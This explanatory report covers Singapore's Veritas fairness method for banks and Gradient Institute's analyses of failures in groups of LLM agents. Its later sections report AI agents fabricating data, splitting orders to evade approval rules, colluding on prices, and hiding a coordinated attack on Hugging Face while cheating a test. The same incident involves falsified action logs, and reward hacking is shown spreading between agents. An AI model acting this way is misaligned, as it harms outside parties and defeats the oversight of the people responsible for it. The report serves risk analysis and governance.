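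McCalman and Narayanan also disagree about how fairness measures should be used. McCalman wants fairness objectives and constraints that designers can build into a system. Narayanan thinks fairness metrics are at best diagnostics that warn something may be wrong, and should never serve as constraints. The loan illustration partly supports him. A bank could equalise h by cutting its marketing to at-risk customers to a third of current levels, but 28 people in that group would lose loans they would have repaid. Someone has to consider the benefits as well before deciding that the constraint has made the system fairer. But a diagnostic is easy to ignore when acting on it costs money, and a bank needs some rule for future customers. It is probably better to set a constraint and require the owners to revisit it whenever the harms analysis shows that it hurts the people it was meant to protect.

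### The 2022 revision and what banks did with it

Other members took over in the second phase. In February 2022 the consortium, by then 27 firms, released five white papers, according to an MAS announcement on Mondo Visione. Swiss Re and Accenture refined the fairness method and applied it to insurance underwriting. Other teams wrote methods for transparency and for ethics and accountability. The announcement does not list Gradient Institute among the four core teams, so it provides no basis for crediting McCalman with the revision.

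Accenture and Bank of China led development of an open-source toolkit that automates the calculations. PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*, the download page for a later version, describes how it works. The user supplies predictions, true outcomes and the groups to compare, then sets a fairness threshold and a few options, such as whether to prioritize benefits. The software computes the fairness measures, plots accuracy against fairness, tests what happens when each protected attribute is left out, and offers ways to reduce bias. One of its demonstrations is a loan-marketing model.

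The software selects a primary fairness measure automatically unless the user specifies one. Its options reflect a little of the harms analysis, and users can add their own measures. But a hurried team could still get a respectable-looking report without asking whom its system might hurt, a habit McCalman had tried to reverse.

The team tried the original method on live systems at two large banks, according to Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance*. The Singaporean bank OCBC adapted the toolkit for its data scientists and cut the time to compute fairness on 10 million rows from about 100 minutes to 10, according to iTnews Asia's *OCBC tweaks MAS-led Veritas project's open-source toolkit*. Speed matters because developers try many versions of a model and won't check each one if every check takes hours. In June 2023 MAS said that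 seven institutions, including DBS, HSBC, OCBC and UOB, had piloted the method within their own governance, Mondo Visione reported. One of their lessons was to match governance to risk. This is decent evidence that banks found the method workable, but showing that any customer got a fairer decision would take published results from before and after banks used it.

### Singapore's rules in 2026

The Veritas method was voluntary, and McCalman hoped that regulators would draw on it. MAS has since moved towards firmer expectations for AI in general. It consulted on draft guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026, and the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore*, describes them as complementing the FEAT principles. In March 2026 MAS published a risk management toolkit developed with 24 firms, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI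 Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks, and firms must manage them throughout a system's life, including when the AI comes from another company. Firms can scale their efforts to the risk. According to Fintech News Singapore, the draft required them to assess that risk by impact, complexity and reliance. These criteria are close to McCalman's list, but he may not have influenced the draft, since banks were already ranking their models by risk when he wrote.

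According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle by October 2028. The draft put fairness among the life-cycle controls. If the final text keeps it there, the regulator will expect banks to have fairness controls in place by October 2028, almost eight years after the publication of the Veritas method.

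Regulators elsewhere are still working on the question MAS asked at the start. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from France's financial supervisor, examines how firms can distinguish between customers by risk, as their business requires, without treating some of them unfairly. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

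## Gradient Institute's reports on the risks of interacting AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano published Gradient Institute's first report on AI agents in July 2025, with support from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Dustin Venini joined them for a second report, which the department funded and released in August 2026. The first report will be about two years old when MAS consults on AI agents. McCalman is not an author of either report and is not thanked in either, so the views in them are not his.

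An LLM agent combines a large language model with software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with tools such as email or a database, observe the result and repeat. It takes actions itself, whereas the bank systems that McCalman's method assesses mostly make predictions for people or other software to act on. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that interact. For instance, when a company hires someone, its HR agent might send requests to an IT agent to create accounts and to a finance agent to set up pay.

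### Six ways for a group of agents to fail

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider agents that all belong to one organisation. Their main claim is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They support it with six failure modes, which are specific ways a system can fail, regardless of likelihood or severity, and illustrate each with an invented workplace.

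In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and the others build on it. For example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The procurement agent rushes in materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A person would probably have questioned a tenfold jump, but language models tend to accept what another agent gives them.

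A communication failure can happen even when every message is true. For example, during a power cut, the agent managing the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of danger but cannot yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. When they do, the substation fails again.

Agents can also agree on something false. In monoculture collapse, this happens because they run on the same or similar models. For example, five fraud-detection agents adapted from one base model all miss the same new scheme, and the company mistakes their agreement for certainty. Conformity bias instead develops during discussion. For example, a consulting firm asks a panel of agents for a marketing plan, one agent pushes social media early on, and the others go along with it, ignoring trade shows and partnerships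 that would have suited the product better. Having the agents answer before they see each other's answers reduces conformity, but it doesn't correct a weakness they shared from the start.

An agent with a deficient theory of mind fails to work out what other agents know or will do. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts that demand for retro games consoles will surge by 300%. The inventory agent orders huge numbers of them, assuming the price will stay the same, but the pricing agent raises it by 250%. The consoles then sit unsold in a warehouse.

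Mixed motives cause trouble when agents have competing targets. For example, one agent must keep products in stock, while another must limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The cash agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

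The two retail examples support the main claim best, because every agent in them does its own job well. The manufacturer's cascade is weaker support because it starts with an agent that cannot reliably read a chart, a flaw that a good test of that agent alone might have revealed. The other agents only make its mistake far more expensive.

In 2025 Gradient Institute had little public data on real failures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four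 days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the failure.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Companies may use several agents to check the same work, but extra reviewers help only if they miss different things. Suppose that three agents review a set of invoices and that each misses 10% of the errors. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is

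0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the three reviewers always fail together, all three miss 10% of the time, and the second and third add nothing. The table also includes a case in between, where half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share.

| How the reviewers fail | Errors all three miss, of 10,000 | With a fourth reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 1 |
| Half of the misses shared | 501 | 500 |
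| Always together | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, all three reviewers miss the 500 errors in their shared blind spot. Each also misses 500 of the other 9,500, but all three miss only about one of those in common. So even a partly shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of adding reviewers.

Real models make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question, so it can't be used to fill in the table. A company can measure this by planting known errors in its own invoices and counting how many get past every reviewer.

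### What a test can establish

The invoice test is only useful if the planted errors resemble real ones. Reid and colleagues discuss this as a problem of validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures and supports the decision they want to base on it. They ask whether a test covers the relevant cases, whether its scores predict real outcomes, and whether its results carry over to other settings. The number of messages in which agents express agreement, for instance, may be a poor measure of how well they coordinate. Reid and colleagues also want companies to consider the consequences of relying on a test that turned out to be wrong.

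Because no single test can settle all this, they recommend testing in stages:

1. simulations of simplified situations;
2. tests under realistic conditions in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the real world;
3. a small pilot with extra human oversight;
4. full deployment with monitoring.

Each stage exposes the company to more possible harm, so it should investigate any result that conflicts with earlier evidence before starting the next one. The agents must have the same instructions and tools throughout, since even rewording an instruction can change how a group behaves.

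To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate p from a simulation by a safety factor n. A 2% failure rate and a factor of five give an estimate of 10% in deployment. The choice of n is a judgement, and the formula is unreliable for rare failures, because the estimate is zero if none occur in the simulation. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They recommend provoking rare failures deliberately, for instance by adding a malfunctioning agent.

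The reports don't cover how severe a failure would be or how to treat it, because both depend on where a company uses its agents and how much risk it will accept. For example, agents that conform to one another may miss a good idea when brainstorming slogans, but may deprive someone of a job when screening applicants. This limit is sensible for a general guide, but it leaves a company with six failure modes and no order in which to tackle them. A company could start with who might be harmed, as in the Singapore method. The 2025 report helps a little by listing questions about how far and fast a harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Its one general precaution is to control what agents can do instead of trying to perfect their reasoning. A company might, for example, require a person to approve every transfer of money.

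### Who can apply a control

That precaution works only on agents the company controls. The 2026 report extends the analysis to agents from different organisations and sorts systems into three tiers, according to the minimum governance the agents can be assumed to share. The table gives one failure and one control for each tier.

| Governance tier | Failure | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
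| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | A booking agent guesses details missing from a travel request and books a flight from the wrong airport | A form with required fields, so that the agent asks for whatever is missing | The organisation |
| Federated: several organisations accept shared rules | Sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices without communicating | Monitoring of all sellers' prices, with automatic suspension | The marketplace operator |
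| Open: no central authority | One agent registers many identities, which vouch for each other | An identity system that links every agent to a verified person or organisation | No single organisation; it needs public infrastructure |

The pricing agents can collude without being told to. Each one learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so it stops undercutting them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although those algorithms did not use language models. A seller has little reason to stop an agent that is making it money, so the control has to come from the marketplace.

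In the open tier, a company can restrict its own agents and treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile, but it cannot verify who is behind the unknown agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

The authors write that an organisation's tier depends on its deployment decisions, not on how capable its agents are. But they warn that a customer might send an agent to a service designed for people, which would bring an outside agent into the system without the organisation deciding to.

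### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked another company, Hugging Face, without human direction. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers.

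The incident strongly supports the 2025 claim about collections of agents, because nobody could have predicted all this behaviour by testing one agent at a time. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

The incident is harder to reconcile with the reports' practical advice to test in stages. Staged testing depends on the early stages containing any harm, but these agents attacked another company during a test. A sandbox can fail like any other control, so testers need to try to break it before they put capable agents inside.

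The governance tiers have a similar problem. OpenAI ran all the agents, which would put the system in the singular tier, but the harm reached a company that had not agreed to anything. The 2026 report covers agents that leave the channels their owner governs, but it describes an outsider inducing them to leave, whereas these agents found their own way out. Capability can therefore change which risks a company faces even when its deployment decisions stay the same, so a company with very capable agents should also prepare for failures from the outer tiers.

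The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The 2026 report recommends tamper-evident logs for the federated tier, where organisations may distrust each other's records. This incident suggests that a single organisation needs them too, because its own agents may alter its records.

Some details remain uncertain. The investigators had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

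### Unreliability or deception?

In 2025 Reid and colleagues emphasised unreliable agents over deceptive ones. They reasoned that most of the risk to organisations at the time came from models that were not capable enough, though they advised readers to follow research on strategic deception. Their example of an agent that splits its orders to avoid an approval rule doesn't fit that emphasis, because the agent is capable and the problem is how it uses that capability.

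The two problems combined at Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. Hundreds of agents acted on a shared mistake, much as the AI Village agents did with the contact list, but these agents were capable enough to attempt a large, coordinated deception.

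Misconduct, like mistaken beliefs, can spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) offers causal evidence that reward hacking can emerge in large groups of agents and spread through them. An agent reward hacks when it earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

This resembles conformity bias, except that the agents copy a way of cheating instead of a wrong answer. If cheating can spread between agents, testing one agent alone can't show how it will behave in a group. A company that catches an agent cheating should therefore also check the agents that worked with it, and test them together. The experiments cannot show how often this happens in ordinary workplaces. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, also holds equity in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations of companies.

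The 2025 emphasis is still reasonable for many companies, where misread charts and ambiguous messages are probably more common problems than agents conspiring. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in 2026, they found mostly internal assistants whose work people or software could check, and customer-service agents with narrow tasks and strict limits. Few companies had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business.

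The emphasis on honest mistakes no longer suits capable agents with difficult goals and broad access. Gradient Institute's 2026 report gives much more space to deceptive bargaining, collusion and hidden signals between agents. For example, it recommends that some tests tell an agent nobody is monitoring it and check whether its behaviour changes. A company that expects only honest mistakes will look for them in its agents' logs and explanations. If the agents may be deceptive, it also needs records they cannot alter and limits they cannot remove.

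### Advice to government

The 2026 report makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies problems that no single company can solve. For example, no one has the authority to issue and revoke identities for agents across the open internet, and companies seldom share what they learn from failures they find internally. The institute has advised government more directly in other work. Simpson-Young, its chief executive, gave evidence to the Senate in 2024, and the institute responded to the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, in 2025. Its policy work also includes the *Guidance for AI Adoption* that the government published in October 2025.
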